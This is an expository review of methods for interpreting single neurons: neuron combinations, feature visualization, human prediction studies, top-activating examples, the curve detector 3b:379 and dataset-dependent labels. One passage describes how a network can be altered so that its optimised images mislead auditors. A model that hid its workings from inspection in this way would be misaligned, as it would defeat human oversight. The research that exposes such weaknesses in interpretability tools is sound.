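A random direction is a weak baseline. In a layer of 256 neurons it mixes all of them, so single neurons could outperform it and still do worse than a well-chosen mixture of ten. Fong and Vedaldi tested this on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They kept the Broden labels and the 0.5% threshold, and found the best single neuron for each concept. They then learned a weight for every neuron in the layer, so that the weighted sum of the thresholded activations located the concept as accurately as possible. For both methods, they reported results on images they had not used to choose the neuron or the weights.

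In the first layer, the weighted combination of neurons marked out 91.6% of concepts at least as well as the best single neuron did. In the last convolutional layer, it did so for 75.7%. On the easier task of deciding whether a concept was anywhere in the image, it did at least as well for between 85% and 90% of concepts in every layer. Most exceptions were concepts with few training examples or very small objects, which made the weights hard to learn. Accuracy in marking out concepts stopped improving at about 16 neurons for objects and about 8 for parts and materials. Single neurons also missed many instances of a concept. In many images of dogs and trains, the best neuron for the concept never exceeded its threshold where the object was.

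They also found neurons that served several concepts. One neuron in the last convolutional layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, and about 15% of the neurons in the first layer were the best available match for at least 20 concepts.

These results count against the idea that a neuron fully encodes a concept such as "dog", but they are weaker evidence on whether neurons are good units. A combination has an advantage because a single neuron is just a combination with all the other weights at zero. More importantly, Broden's concepts may not be the network's features. If one neuron detects snouts, another floppy ears and a third fur, each has a clear meaning, but a weighted sum of the three will still detect dogs better than any one of them. The same result would appear if no neuron had a clear meaning and the network spread "dog" over many neurons that each respond to a mix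 of things. Net2Vec does not distinguish between these cases, but it does show that the combinations draw on neurons that are informative by themselves. For 82% of concepts in the last convolutional layer, neurons that did better alone also tended to have larger weights in the combination.

Fong and Vedaldi included GoogLeNet in a wider comparison, but tested only its final module, which the Distill articles call mixed5b. In the networks trained with labels, including GoogLeNet, combinations of neurons outperformed single neurons by a factor of two to four. But the neurons in mixed5b are the hardest to interpret, so this result is weak evidence about the earlier layers.

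In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared neurons, the original axes of a layer, with rotated axes in 12 language models. They matched each target, such as a neuron in another model or a linguistic property, to the single direction that correlated with it best, then measured the correlation on new data. Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but the original axes did better in all 12 comparisons. A rotation learned for the purpose did far better than the original axes on every kind of target.

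The axes in this study belong to the residual stream, a running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. No activation function acts on these axes individually, but language models also have neurons inside each layer, where one does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that could account for how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. Sets of neurons taken directly after the activation function were about 100 times smaller than sets taken after the next linear step, which mixes the neurons. This difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but the linear step also changes the number of units, so the comparison doesn't test rotation alone. With a better attribution method, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and neurons did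 as well as the features of sparse autoencoders.

The evidence favours neurons more in convolutional networks than in the residual stream. De Varda and colleagues cite earlier work by Meenakshi Khosla, one of their co-authors, which applied the same procedure to convolutional networks and found that the original neurons came much closer to the best possible rotation.

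## What can an image optimised to excite a neuron tell us?

Most labels in the Distill articles rest partly on feature visualization, in which a program starts from random noise and changes the image step by step until it strongly excites a chosen neuron. The resulting image shows one thing that makes the neuron fire. It may not show what the neuron normally responds to, and tests with people suggest that ordinary photographs are at least as good a guide to that.

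### From noise to a picture

During training, the images stay fixed and the weights change. In feature visualization, the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The same kind of calculation gives the gradient, which here lists how fast the activation would rise if each colour value of each pixel rose slightly. The program then moves every value a little in the direction that helps:

$$I_{t+1}=I_t+\eta\,\nabla_I J(I_t)$$

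Here $I_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\eta$ is the step size, and $J$ is the quantity to increase. If $J$ is the activation at one position, the pattern develops around it. If $J$ covers the whole channel, the pattern can appear anywhere and often repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the whole channel for most of the images in *Feature Visualization*. In mixed3a, where each position depends on only a small part of the image, the results look like a tiled texture. By mixed4c, the patterns are complex enough that optimising for a single position often helps.

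Without constraints, this procedure fills the image with noise and fine, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron strongly but do not occur in real life. After enough steps, some of what the neuron detects usually appears too, but the fine patterns dominate. The network's architecture seems to be part of the cause. A layer that moves its patch two pixels at a time covers some pixels more often than others, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and pooling has a similar effect. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not fully understand the problem, but they linked it to adversarial examples, which are images changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, in ways that make a network give a wrong answer.

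### Restraining the image

One remedy is to penalise fine detail directly. The program can subtract a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, called total variation, or blur the image slightly at each step. Both methods also suppress real edges, which is a drawback because many neurons in the early layers detect edges.

Another method is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. A pattern that depends on the exact alignment of pixels loses its effect after a small shift, but an eye or a curve still excites the neuron. For most of their images, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 steps. At each step, they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, changed its size by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

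The strongest restraint is a learned prior, a second model trained on real images. For example, the program can adjust the inputs of an image generator instead of the pixels. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it can be unclear which parts come from the neuron and which from the generator. A generator that mostly draws whole dogs might produce a whole dog for a neuron that responds only to eyes.

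*Feature Visualization* places all these methods on a scale from optimisation without restraint to a simple search for real images that excite the neuron. Stronger restraints make the image more realistic, but they also bring back the misleading correlations found in real photographs.

The article's main technical contribution was to change the quantities that the program adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations of brightness to stripes one pixel wide, and the Fourier transform calculates the strength and position of each wave. In photographs the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones. The program therefore adjusts a set of wave coefficients $z$ and builds the image from them:

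$$I=C\,\mathcal{F}^{-1}(s\odot z)$$

The factors $s$ shrink the fine waves, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves into an image, and $C$ restores the correlations between red, green and blue that the researchers measured in the training photographs. If $s$ is 1 for a broad wave and 0.1 for a fine one, the fine wave grows about a tenth as fast in the image, because Adam, the optimiser they used, changes each coefficient by roughly the same amount.

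This change of coordinates, called preconditioning, changes the path the search takes and possibly the image it ends on, but not which images excite the neuron most. The researchers could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a restraint. The images kept improving slowly with many more steps, which suggests the search had not finished. But preconditioning reduced the fine patterns even when all other restraints were off.

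Researchers still use much of this recipe, though often on learned directions instead of neurons. *SALVE* (2025) combines a noise start, a total-variation penalty and random transformations to visualise the features of a sparse autoencoder. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) takes a similar approach with Fourier coefficients. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), however, warns that hand-designed restraints may introduce outside biases. It adds that methods which steer an image generator with a text prompt lose information when they turn an image into words, especially for units inside a network.

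### One neuron, several images

A single optimised image can show just one of the things that excite a neuron. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimises several images at once and rewards them for differing from each other. To compare them, it uses a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer fires together. For image $a$, the entry for channels $i$ and $j$ is

$$G^{(a)}_{ij}=\sum_{x,y}h^{(a)}_i(x,y)\,h^{(a)}_j(x,y)$$

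The diversity term treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and adds up the cosine similarities between the lists, with a minus sign:

$$C_{\text{diversity}}=-\sum_a\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{\mathrm{vec}(G^{(a)})\cdot\mathrm{vec}(G^{(b)})}{\lVert\mathrm{vec}(G^{(a)})\rVert\,\lVert\mathrm{vec}(G^{(b)})\rVert}$$

The program maximises this term together with the activation. Take a layer with two channels and two positions. In one image, both channels output 1 at both positions, so every entry of the matrix is 2. In another, each channel outputs 1 at a different position and 0 at the other, so the matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The similarity of the two is about 0.71, while two identical images would score 1. Because the matrix sums over positions, moving a pattern to another part of the image hardly changes the matrix. To lower the similarity, the program has to change the pattern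 itself.

Neuron 143 of mixed4a shows how a single optimised image can mislead. The image contains two eyes and edges that curve only downward, so a reader would probably call the neuron a detector for the tops of dog heads. When several images are optimised with a diversity term, some have no eyes and one has edges that curve upward. The feature they share is mostly fur texture. Real images broadly confirm that this texture excites the neuron, and they include a spoon whose texture and colour are close enough to dog fur to excite it too.

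The diversity term also helps to check whether a neuron responds to more than one kind of thing. For neuron 4e:55 it produced cats and foxes but also cars. For the curve detectors it produced only curves, which *Curve Detectors* treats as strong evidence that no other kind of stimulus excites these neurons about as much as curves do. The check could still miss a weaker second response, because the program always looks for strong activations. The term can also suggest a response that the neuron does not have, since pushing the images to differ sometimes adds unrelated details such as eyes.

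### What the causal argument proves

The main argument for optimised images is that they separate causes from correlations. Photographs of dog faces nearly always contain dog eyes, so they cannot show whether a neuron responds to the eye or the whole face. Olah and colleagues argued that whatever appears in a curve detector's optimised image is there because it raised the activation. Their argument should apply to any neuron, because an optimised image starts as noise.

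This is slightly too strong, because the restraints and the diversity term also influence what appears. The basic point is still sound, because the finished image makes the neuron fire and the program found it by following the neuron's own gradient. The same case is much harder to make for some newer methods. In *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026), for instance, a generator produces realistic images without optimising each one, so a detail may appear only because the generator learned to draw it.

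Optimised images can reveal a pattern that real examples don't show. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) studies a feature in an image-generating model. The feature's real examples vary so much that no common theme is visible, but the optimised images consistently showed diagonal compositions, whichever random start the program used. Someone with only the real examples would probably have given up on this feature.

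But the argument shows only that the image is sufficient to excite the neuron, not that each part of the image is necessary or that the neuron usually fires for similar things. "Dog head" was the wrong label for neuron 143, even though the eyes in the first image may well have raised its activation.

Optimised images can also excite a neuron far more strongly than real images do. *Curve Detectors* calls them "superstimuli" and asks whether they represent a neuron's ordinary behaviour, since the neuron might respond quite differently at lower activations. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, found that optimised images for InceptionV1 almost always excited neurons about ten times as strongly as even the most exciting photographs. When they stopped the optimisation at the level of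 the photographs, the images had little colour contrast and hardly showed anything meaningful. So the clear picture that a researcher uses to label a neuron comes from activations that real images do not reach. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model of brain responses, where an optimised image activated the face area roughly four times as strongly as a photograph of a face.

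### Can people predict what a neuron will do?

If an optimised image explains a neuron, it should help a person predict how the neuron responds to new images. Borowski and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly excited a neuron and nine that had the opposite effect. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to choose the one that strongly excited the neuron. The eighteen reference images were optimised in some trials and photographs in others.

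The first experiment used 45 neurons from all nine Inception modules and ten participants who knew the field. They chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and close to 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, without any reference images. Optimised images therefore carry information. But the researchers had also included photographs as a simple baseline, and with these the score rose to 92%, and participants were more confident and nearly four seconds faster.

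The second experiment, with 80 neurons and 23 people, gave a larger gap of 72% to 91% in the same arrangement. When participants saw only one strongly exciting image, they scored about 65% with an optimised image and 73% with a photograph. Experts did no better than lay people. Neurons the researchers picked for clarity were at most slightly easier than random ones, which is some evidence that the published examples are not wildly unrepresentative.

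Photographs have an advantage here because the new images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is fair, because the purpose of an explanation is to describe how a network handles natural images. This seems right if the question is what a neuron normally does, but less so if the question is which part of a photograph the neuron responds to. The test was also deliberately easy. The two photographs came from opposite ends of the neuron's range, so the 82% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical figure.

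The averages hide large differences between neurons. For one neuron in mixed4d, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with optimised images, but nine did with photographs. For one in mixed5b, the reverse was true. In mixed3a, photographs clearly showed that one neuron distinguished horizontal from vertical stripes, while the lines in the optimised images seemed to run in random directions. Borowski and colleagues suspect that the diversity term and settings not adapted to the layer were partly responsible. Some of the failures may therefore come from how these images were optimised rather than from optimisation in general.

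*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested the causal claim more directly. The researchers started with photographs that strongly excited a neuron and made two copies of each. They covered a square in each copy, placed to lower the neuron's activation as much as possible in one and to keep it as high as possible in the other. A person who knows what causes the neuron to fire should be able to pick the copy that excites it more.

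The experiment covered 18 neurons, with 50 online participants for each type of reference image. Participants were right about 67% of the time with optimised images and 60% of the time with no reference images. Photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimised images, and photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch all gave 66% or 67%. Two simple rules that ignore the neuron, such as choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible, reached 63%. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only slightly higher than the online participants.

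This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that optimised images give people a special understanding of causes. The test measures what people can learn from the images, so it doesn't show that the images misrepresent causes. The covered square's sides were also 40% as long as the image's, which made it too large to separate the effect of an eye from that of the fur around it. Participants found most neurons hard whatever they were shown. The same researchers repeated the earlier experiment with 260 online participants and again found a clear lead for photographs, 84% to 65%.

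Both studies used the 2017 recipe, but later methods produce clearer images. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, which fixes the strength of each wave that makes up the image and adjusts only its position. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of MACO on three networks with the same kind of covered photographs. The results also depended on the network, and a vision transformer was the hardest to interpret overall. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks and found no benefit from larger models or datasets.

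*VITAL* (2025) goes further than MACO by matching the optimised image's statistics to those of real images. In two user studies, people found that its images described given labels or photographs more clearly than those of other methods. This is progress, but an image can clearly describe photographs a person already sees without helping them predict the neuron's response to new ones.

### Images that mislead

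Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether an optimised image has to have anything to do with a neuron's normal behaviour. They showed that it does not by adding a small circuit to InceptionV1. Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. A separate classifier outputs $E=1$ for a natural image and $E=0$ for an image from any stage of the optimisation. With a large constant $k$, the new unit $A$ is in effect

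$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE)+\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(F-k(1-E)\bigr)$$

For a photograph, the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During optimisation, the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its optimised image shows a doughnut. The classifier can easily distinguish the two cases, because an image that starts as noise looks unlike a photograph throughout optimisation. It was right 99.5% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer the optimised image of a different unit, and could also make units display the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

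They achieved a similar effect in ResNet-50 without a classifier. They added units that stay inactive at the activation levels photographs cause and switch on only at the much higher levels that optimisation reaches. All 512 neurons in one layer then had nearly the same optimised image, and accuracy did not change. The method exploits the gap between these levels, which Borowski and colleagues had measured. In an audit, a regulator therefore could not rely on such images from a company with something to hide. Nobody tampered with the InceptionV1 that the Distill group studied, so for that network the result shows only that optimised images could be misleading.

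Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined the ordinary InceptionV1. They made an optimised image for each class and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of the same class. A score of 1 means the activations were as similar as those of two photographs of the same class, and 0 means they were as similar as those of photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. An optimised cat image therefore activates the cat output, but in most layers its activations resemble those of a cat photograph no more than an aeroplane photograph's do.

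They conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. This is a serious problem for the class outputs that they tested. The implications for a curve detector in mixed3b are less clear, because only a few layers separate it from the pixels, and an optimised curve has much less freedom to differ from a real one than an optimised cat has. The published result does not show whether the images for hidden neurons would pass the same test.

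The paper's last argument is that even a perfect optimiser finds only the inputs where a function is highest or lowest, which give little information about its values in between. For example, if $c$ measures how curved a line is, from 0 (straight) to 1 (a perfect curve), one neuron might output $c$ and another $c^{10}$. Both have the same strongest and weakest inputs and the same outputs there, but at $c=0.8$ the first outputs 0.8 and the second about 0.11. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a neuron's output from the two extremes can guarantee a better prediction than always guessing their midpoint.

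The proof concerns what optimised images can guarantee in the worst case. In practice, the images helped people predict a neuron's response. They helped a lot when people chose between two different photographs, but only slightly when people chose between two partly covered copies of the same photograph. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the images are useful. They recommend them for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it, and always together with real examples.

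The Distill researchers claimed less for the images than some of these criticisms suggest. In 2020 they wrote that an optimised image is like a variable name in a computer program, replacing an arbitrary number such as 4b:409 with something easier to remember, and that they did not intend it to capture all of a neuron's behaviour. This is a good answer to the complaint that the images are incomplete, but a weaker one when the image is part of the evidence, as in the first of their seven arguments for curve detectors. A name can also be wrong. For example, anyone who named neuron 143 after its first image would then have looked for dog heads in the next layer's weights.

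## Do a neuron's strongest examples show what it usually does?

Researchers usually pair an optimised image with the real images that excite the neuron most. These images are an unusual sample, because most of a neuron's activity may be far below the top of its range. *Feature Visualization* pointed out in 2017 that a dataset can supply images from the whole activation spectrum, while optimisation mostly gives extreme examples. The Distill team examined that spectrum most closely for one curve detector, 3b:379, and found that its strong responses are reliably to curves but that it seldom responds strongly.

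### What a list of top images leaves out

Suppose 50 of the 60 images that most strongly activate a neuron show lamps. Some researchers would call it a lamp detector because their rule requires more than 75% of the top 60 images to belong to one category. ImageNet has roughly 1,200 training images per category, so those 50 are about 4% of its lamps, and the neuron might not respond to any of the others.

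Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared this rule with measures that use every image. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. For each neuron they then looked for the category and the activation threshold with the highest score on

$$\text{informedness}=\text{hit rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}$$

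The hit rate is the share of the category's images above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images above it. With 1,000 categories, a false-alarm rate of 1% puts about ten times as many other images above the threshold as there are lamp images in total. Even the most selective neurons had a poor hit rate, a high false-alarm rate or both, and the top-60 rule made them look much better than they were. Gale and colleagues found the same problem in a few neurons of GoogLeNet that the Network Dissection method had labelled as object detectors.

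They conclude that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. But detecting a whole object category is a demanding standard, since a neuron that detects lampshades would fail this test and could still have a clear meaning. The result is good evidence against labeling neurons from their top images alone, but much weaker evidence that neurons lack clear meanings.

### Neuron 3b:379 from top to bottom

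The team studied a single neuron because part of the work had to be done by hand. They began with the distribution of its pre-activations over ImageNet, since the values before the ReLU also show how close a silent neuron is to firing. The mean was about −200, and the neuron fired in 11% of cases. Above zero, the probability of an activation fell exponentially with its size.

They then drew images at random from different parts of this distribution and found a gradual change:

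| Pre-activation | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves similar to the neuron's optimised image |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, for example too flat or at a slightly wrong angle |
| Near zero | Straight lines or images without arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred angle |

A list of top images would have shown only the first row. The last row shows that curves at the wrong angle actively inhibit the neuron, rather than just failing to activate it. The middle rows help check whether the neuron might also respond, more weakly, to something unrelated, which optimised images could not settle. The weak examples mostly looked like poorer versions of the strong ones.

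People easily see what they expect in a grid of pictures, so Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images without seeing the activations. The team had divided the range into bands of 100 activation units and drawn the same number of images from each. A purely random draw of 800 would have included only about 88 on which the neuron fired, nearly all of them weakly. Cammarata sorted the images into four classes:

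- **Curve:** a curve at an angle similar to that in the optimised image, across most of the picture's width.
- **Imperfect curve:** a similar curve with at least one significant defect, such as an angle that interrupts the arc.
- **Unrelated:** no curve.
- **Opposing curve:** a curve more than 45 degrees from the preferred angle.

The classes separated cleanly by activation. Many images that made the neuron fire, however, had ended up in the "unrelated" class.

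### The curve or the clock

Many of the images that activated 3b:379 most were of clocks. An activation is one number for a whole patch, so we can't tell from it whether the neuron responded to the clock's curved rim or to the clock as an object.

The team used attribution to calculate how much each neuron in mixed3a contributed to the response of 3b:379. They then optimised an image to excite the contributing neurons together, each in proportion to the size of its contribution. The target was $|W\odot h|$, where $h$ holds the activations in mixed3a, $W$ holds the weights, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. Because the target used absolute values, the image also included features that had inhibited 3b:379. The results showed that 3b:379 was responding to the curves in the photographs, so it was not a clock detector.

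The team applied the same method to the images Cammarata had marked as unrelated, and it revealed faint curves in many of them. Looking at hundreds of curved images had left him with afterimages, so he could no longer tell a subtle curve from an illusion. The team suggests that 3b:379 detects curves better than a person in these cases.

Attribution is more convincing on the clocks than on the faint curves. The method can only show what the neurons in mixed3a detect. That layer also has curve detectors, which help to build those in mixed3b, so almost anything that excites 3b:379, including a chance arrangement of edges, is likely to look somewhat curved in the picture. A second person labelling the same photographs would have been a more independent check.

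### Most of the firing is weak

Drawing equal numbers from each band hides how common each band is. When the team weighted the labels by how often each activation occurs in ImageNet, the strong responses became too rare to see on the graph. The neuron usually doesn't fire, and when it does, it usually fires very weakly. Most of the images that count as curves also fell in the range where it fired weakly or not at all, so this curve detector appears to miss most curves.

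Labelling errors may explain part of this. In a hypothetical set of a million patches, suppose 890,000 leave the neuron silent and 1,000 contain a clear curve that excites it strongly. If a labeller wrongly sees a curve in 1% of the silent patches, that adds 8,900 false curves to the 1,000 real ones. About 90% of the patches labelled as curves would then be in the silent range, even though the neuron responded to every real curve.

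The team attributes the result at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves. For the same reasons, they did not publish a precision-recall curve, the usual graph of how often a detector's positive results are correct against the share of real cases it finds. Leaving it out was reasonable, but it means the labelled photographs cannot show how many real curves 3b:379 misses. To control what was in the image, the team had to draw curves themselves.

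### Weighting each response by its size

Counting patches treats a barely firing neuron and a strongly firing one as equally important. The team therefore used another measure, the contribution to expected value. If $p(a)$ is the probability of activation $a$, its contribution is $a\,p(a)$, and all the contributions together add up to the neuron's average activation. The share that belongs to a class of image $c$ is

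$$S_c=\frac{\int a\,p(a)\,q(c\mid a)\,da}{\int a\,p(a)\,da}$$

where $q(c\mid a)$ is the fraction of hand-labelled images at activation $a$ that fall in class $c$.

A hypothetical neuron is run on 1,000 patches. It outputs 0 for 890 of them, 1 for 100, 10 for nine and 50 for one, which adds up to 100 + 90 + 50 = 240 units. The ten strongest patches are 1% of all patches and 9% of those on which the neuron fires, but they supply 140 units, or 58% of the total. If those ten showed curves and the other hundred did not, curves would account for a small share of the neuron's firings by count, but most of its output when each firing is weighted by its strength.

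For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together made up 55% of the expected value.

The argument for this weighting is that a later neuron's pre-activation is a weighted sum, so an activation of 50 changes it fifty times as much as an activation of 1. Strong responses may matter even more where max pooling discards weaker ones nearby, so the team calls the measure conservative.

The exponential shape of the distribution supports the view that 3b:379 also responds to curves at ordinary activation levels. If positive activations follow an exact exponential distribution with mean $m$, those above $t$ contribute a share $(1+t/m)\,e^{-t/m}$ of the total. Activations above $3m$ are then 5% of all positive activations and contribute about 20% of the total. If 3b:379 follows this pattern, they can supply at most about 20 of the 55 percentage points that come from curves and imperfect curves, so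 at least 35 must come from weaker activations.

Experiments on other image classifiers give some support for discounting weak activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, objected that Network Dissection labels a neuron only from the top 0.5% of its activations. They divided each neuron's non-zero activations into clusters, from lowest to highest, and looked for the combination of concepts that best matched each cluster. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that with this method the lowest cluster often gets a generic label such as "sky or blue", and that most neurons share the same few labels there. Masking the activations with these labels also had the least effect on the network's decisions. But La Rosa and colleagues found that networks' decisions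 depend on several ranges of activation, not only the highest.

More seriously, the measure ignores patches where the neuron doesn't fire, so missing a curve doesn't lower the neuron's score. For the same reason, the measure doesn't penalize labels that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that fires for pets, tested on images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the score is the share of the neuron's active images that fit the label, "pet" and "animal" both score 1. Intersection over union also counts the animals that don't activate the neuron, so "pet" scores 1 and "animal" only 0.5.

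The 55% is a weighted version of the first score. A label such as "curves or straight lines" would score at least as high, and probably higher. The reason to prefer "curves" is the separate observation that straight lines typically left 3b:379's activation near zero.

### The remaining 45%

The team believes the rest of the expected value comes from labelling errors and from noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Edges and angles, which partly match a curve, probably contribute some of it too. The team regards weak responses to these as a natural extension of how the network detects curves, and concludes that any unrelated second function would have to be rare.

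That conclusion depends heavily on the attribution pictures, because nearly half of the neuron's weighted output came from images in which a careful observer saw no suitable curve. The 55% includes imperfect curves, each with at least one significant defect, so a stricter count would be lower. But the figure may be too low if Cammarata overlooked as many faint curves as the pictures suggest.

One person's labels cannot settle this, especially since Cammarata was studying these neurons and knew what they were supposed to detect. Hiding the activations stopped him from fitting his labels to the neuron's output, but his idea of a curve could still differ from other people's. He also labelled images for only one neuron, from the family that the team understood best, so the figure does not generalize to the other nine curve detectors in mixed3b, and even less to a neuron for dog heads.

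### A meaning that changes with the dataset

All the photographs in this study came from ImageNet, and a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who looked at only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and labeled the neuron with confidence.

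This was true of other neurons too. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked pairs of annotators to look for patterns in lists of ten sentences from four text collections. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, compared with 14% of the lists of random sentences. The neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions in the layer produced patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82% of lists.

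The researchers give several reasons for the illusion. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space of activation vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different part of the space in each collection. Neighbours in this space also tend to be alike, as with the images in Szegedy's test of random directions, so the top ten often share a theme. Unusual sentences also contribute. Among the Quora questions, the most outlying 1% filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed these outliers.

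Sampling the whole range within one collection would not have fully solved this. Bolukbasi and colleagues also divided each neuron's range into fifths and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% across all four collections together. Some trends therefore held for one kind of text but not another.

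The result applies only partly to 3b:379. The BERT neurons were axes of the layer's final output, where no ReLU distinguishes them from other directions. The curve detector is also in an early layer, and curves look much the same in most collections of photographs. But a neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1 might well seem to have a different meaning if tested on medical scans or cartoons.

Whether someone sees a pattern also seems to depend a good deal on who does the labelling. In 38% of cases with random sentences, one annotator saw a pattern and the other did not. Across all the lists, the six annotators' averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per list.

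### How researchers sample the range now

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton avoided relying on top images. She divided the range from zero to the highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and drew images at random from each. She cited the BERT result as her reason, although sampling by activation addresses a different problem from the choice of dataset.

Other researchers divide the examples into groups of equal size, such as quarters, instead of activation intervals of equal width. The choice matters when strong activations are rare. For the invented neuron above, equal intervals would put the patch with activation 50 in its own group, so the sample would always include it. If a researcher instead sorted the 110 firing patches into quarters, even the top quarter would contain more patches at 1 than at 10 and 50 combined. Sampling from quarters therefore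 gives a better picture of what the neuron usually does when it fires, but is more likely to miss its rare strong responses.

Much of this sampling now serves automated labelling, in which a language model reads examples and writes the label. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared ways of choosing the examples for features of sparse autoencoders. They tested each label on 100 texts that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not. Labels from the strongest examples were better at ruling out texts that did not activate the feature, but they missed more of the texts that activated it weakly. Labels from examples across the whole range scored higher on average.

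Paulo and colleagues found that a broad sample of examples can correct a label that is too narrow, but can also hide a feature's meaning. One feature responded to the word "buffer". From the strongest examples, the model described something that separates or protects one thing from another. With examples from the whole range, its description also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the label's accuracy at picking out activating texts rose from 74% to 93%. Another feature's strongest examples clearly concerned food, and the label based on them was 89% accurate. With examples from the whole range, the model wrote a vague description of prepositions and articles, which was 54% accurate when guessing would give 50%.

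*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes sampling from across a feature's activation range as typical. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) show human reviewers five examples from each quarter of the range, alongside labels from three language models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples as well as five from each quarter. It also tests the labels on texts where a similar feature fires and the labelled one does not. This is a harder test than using random examples where the feature doesn't fire, just as a curve at a neighbouring angle is a harder test for the curve detector 3b:379 than a patch of sky.

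This change has been smaller in image models. According to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), the existing approach to labelling their features still starts from the images that activate each feature most strongly.

The choice of examples also affects how labels score. A common shortcut is to test a label on a mix of top examples and random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether various scores fall when a correct label is made too broad. The correlation between label and activation almost always fell when they calculated it over all inputs. With 25 top examples and 25 random ones, it fell in only about 60% of cases, because the random examples rarely include inputs that fit the broad label but not the correct one.

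Even with careful sampling, a feature's score can depend on which examples are drawn. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly, using a different random draw of activating examples each time. On three of their four measures, the ten best-scoring features in one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best in another, though the average scores barely changed. A single sample of examples may therefore be enough to judge a whole set of features, but it is unreliable for deciding which individual features have clear meanings.

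## How was it tested that curve detectors respond to curves?

Curves in photographs aren't labeled with their angle or radius, so the Distill team used images they could control. They rotated photographs, drew curves, edges and angles, and recorded how the ten curve detectors in mixed3b responded. They borrowed this approach from neuroscientists, who had used drawn shapes to look for curve-detecting cells in the brain.

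### Four claims about ten neurons

It is fairly easy to show that when one of these neurons fires strongly, the image contains a curve. The team thought that people who still disagreed often had different claims in mind, and separated four of them:

- Causality: the neurons respond to curves, and not to something that tends to accompany curves, such as clocks.
- Generality: they respond to many kinds of curve, tolerate a wide range of radii, and largely ignore colour, brightness and texture.
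- Purity: they have no meaningful second function.
- Family: together, the neurons cover all orientations.

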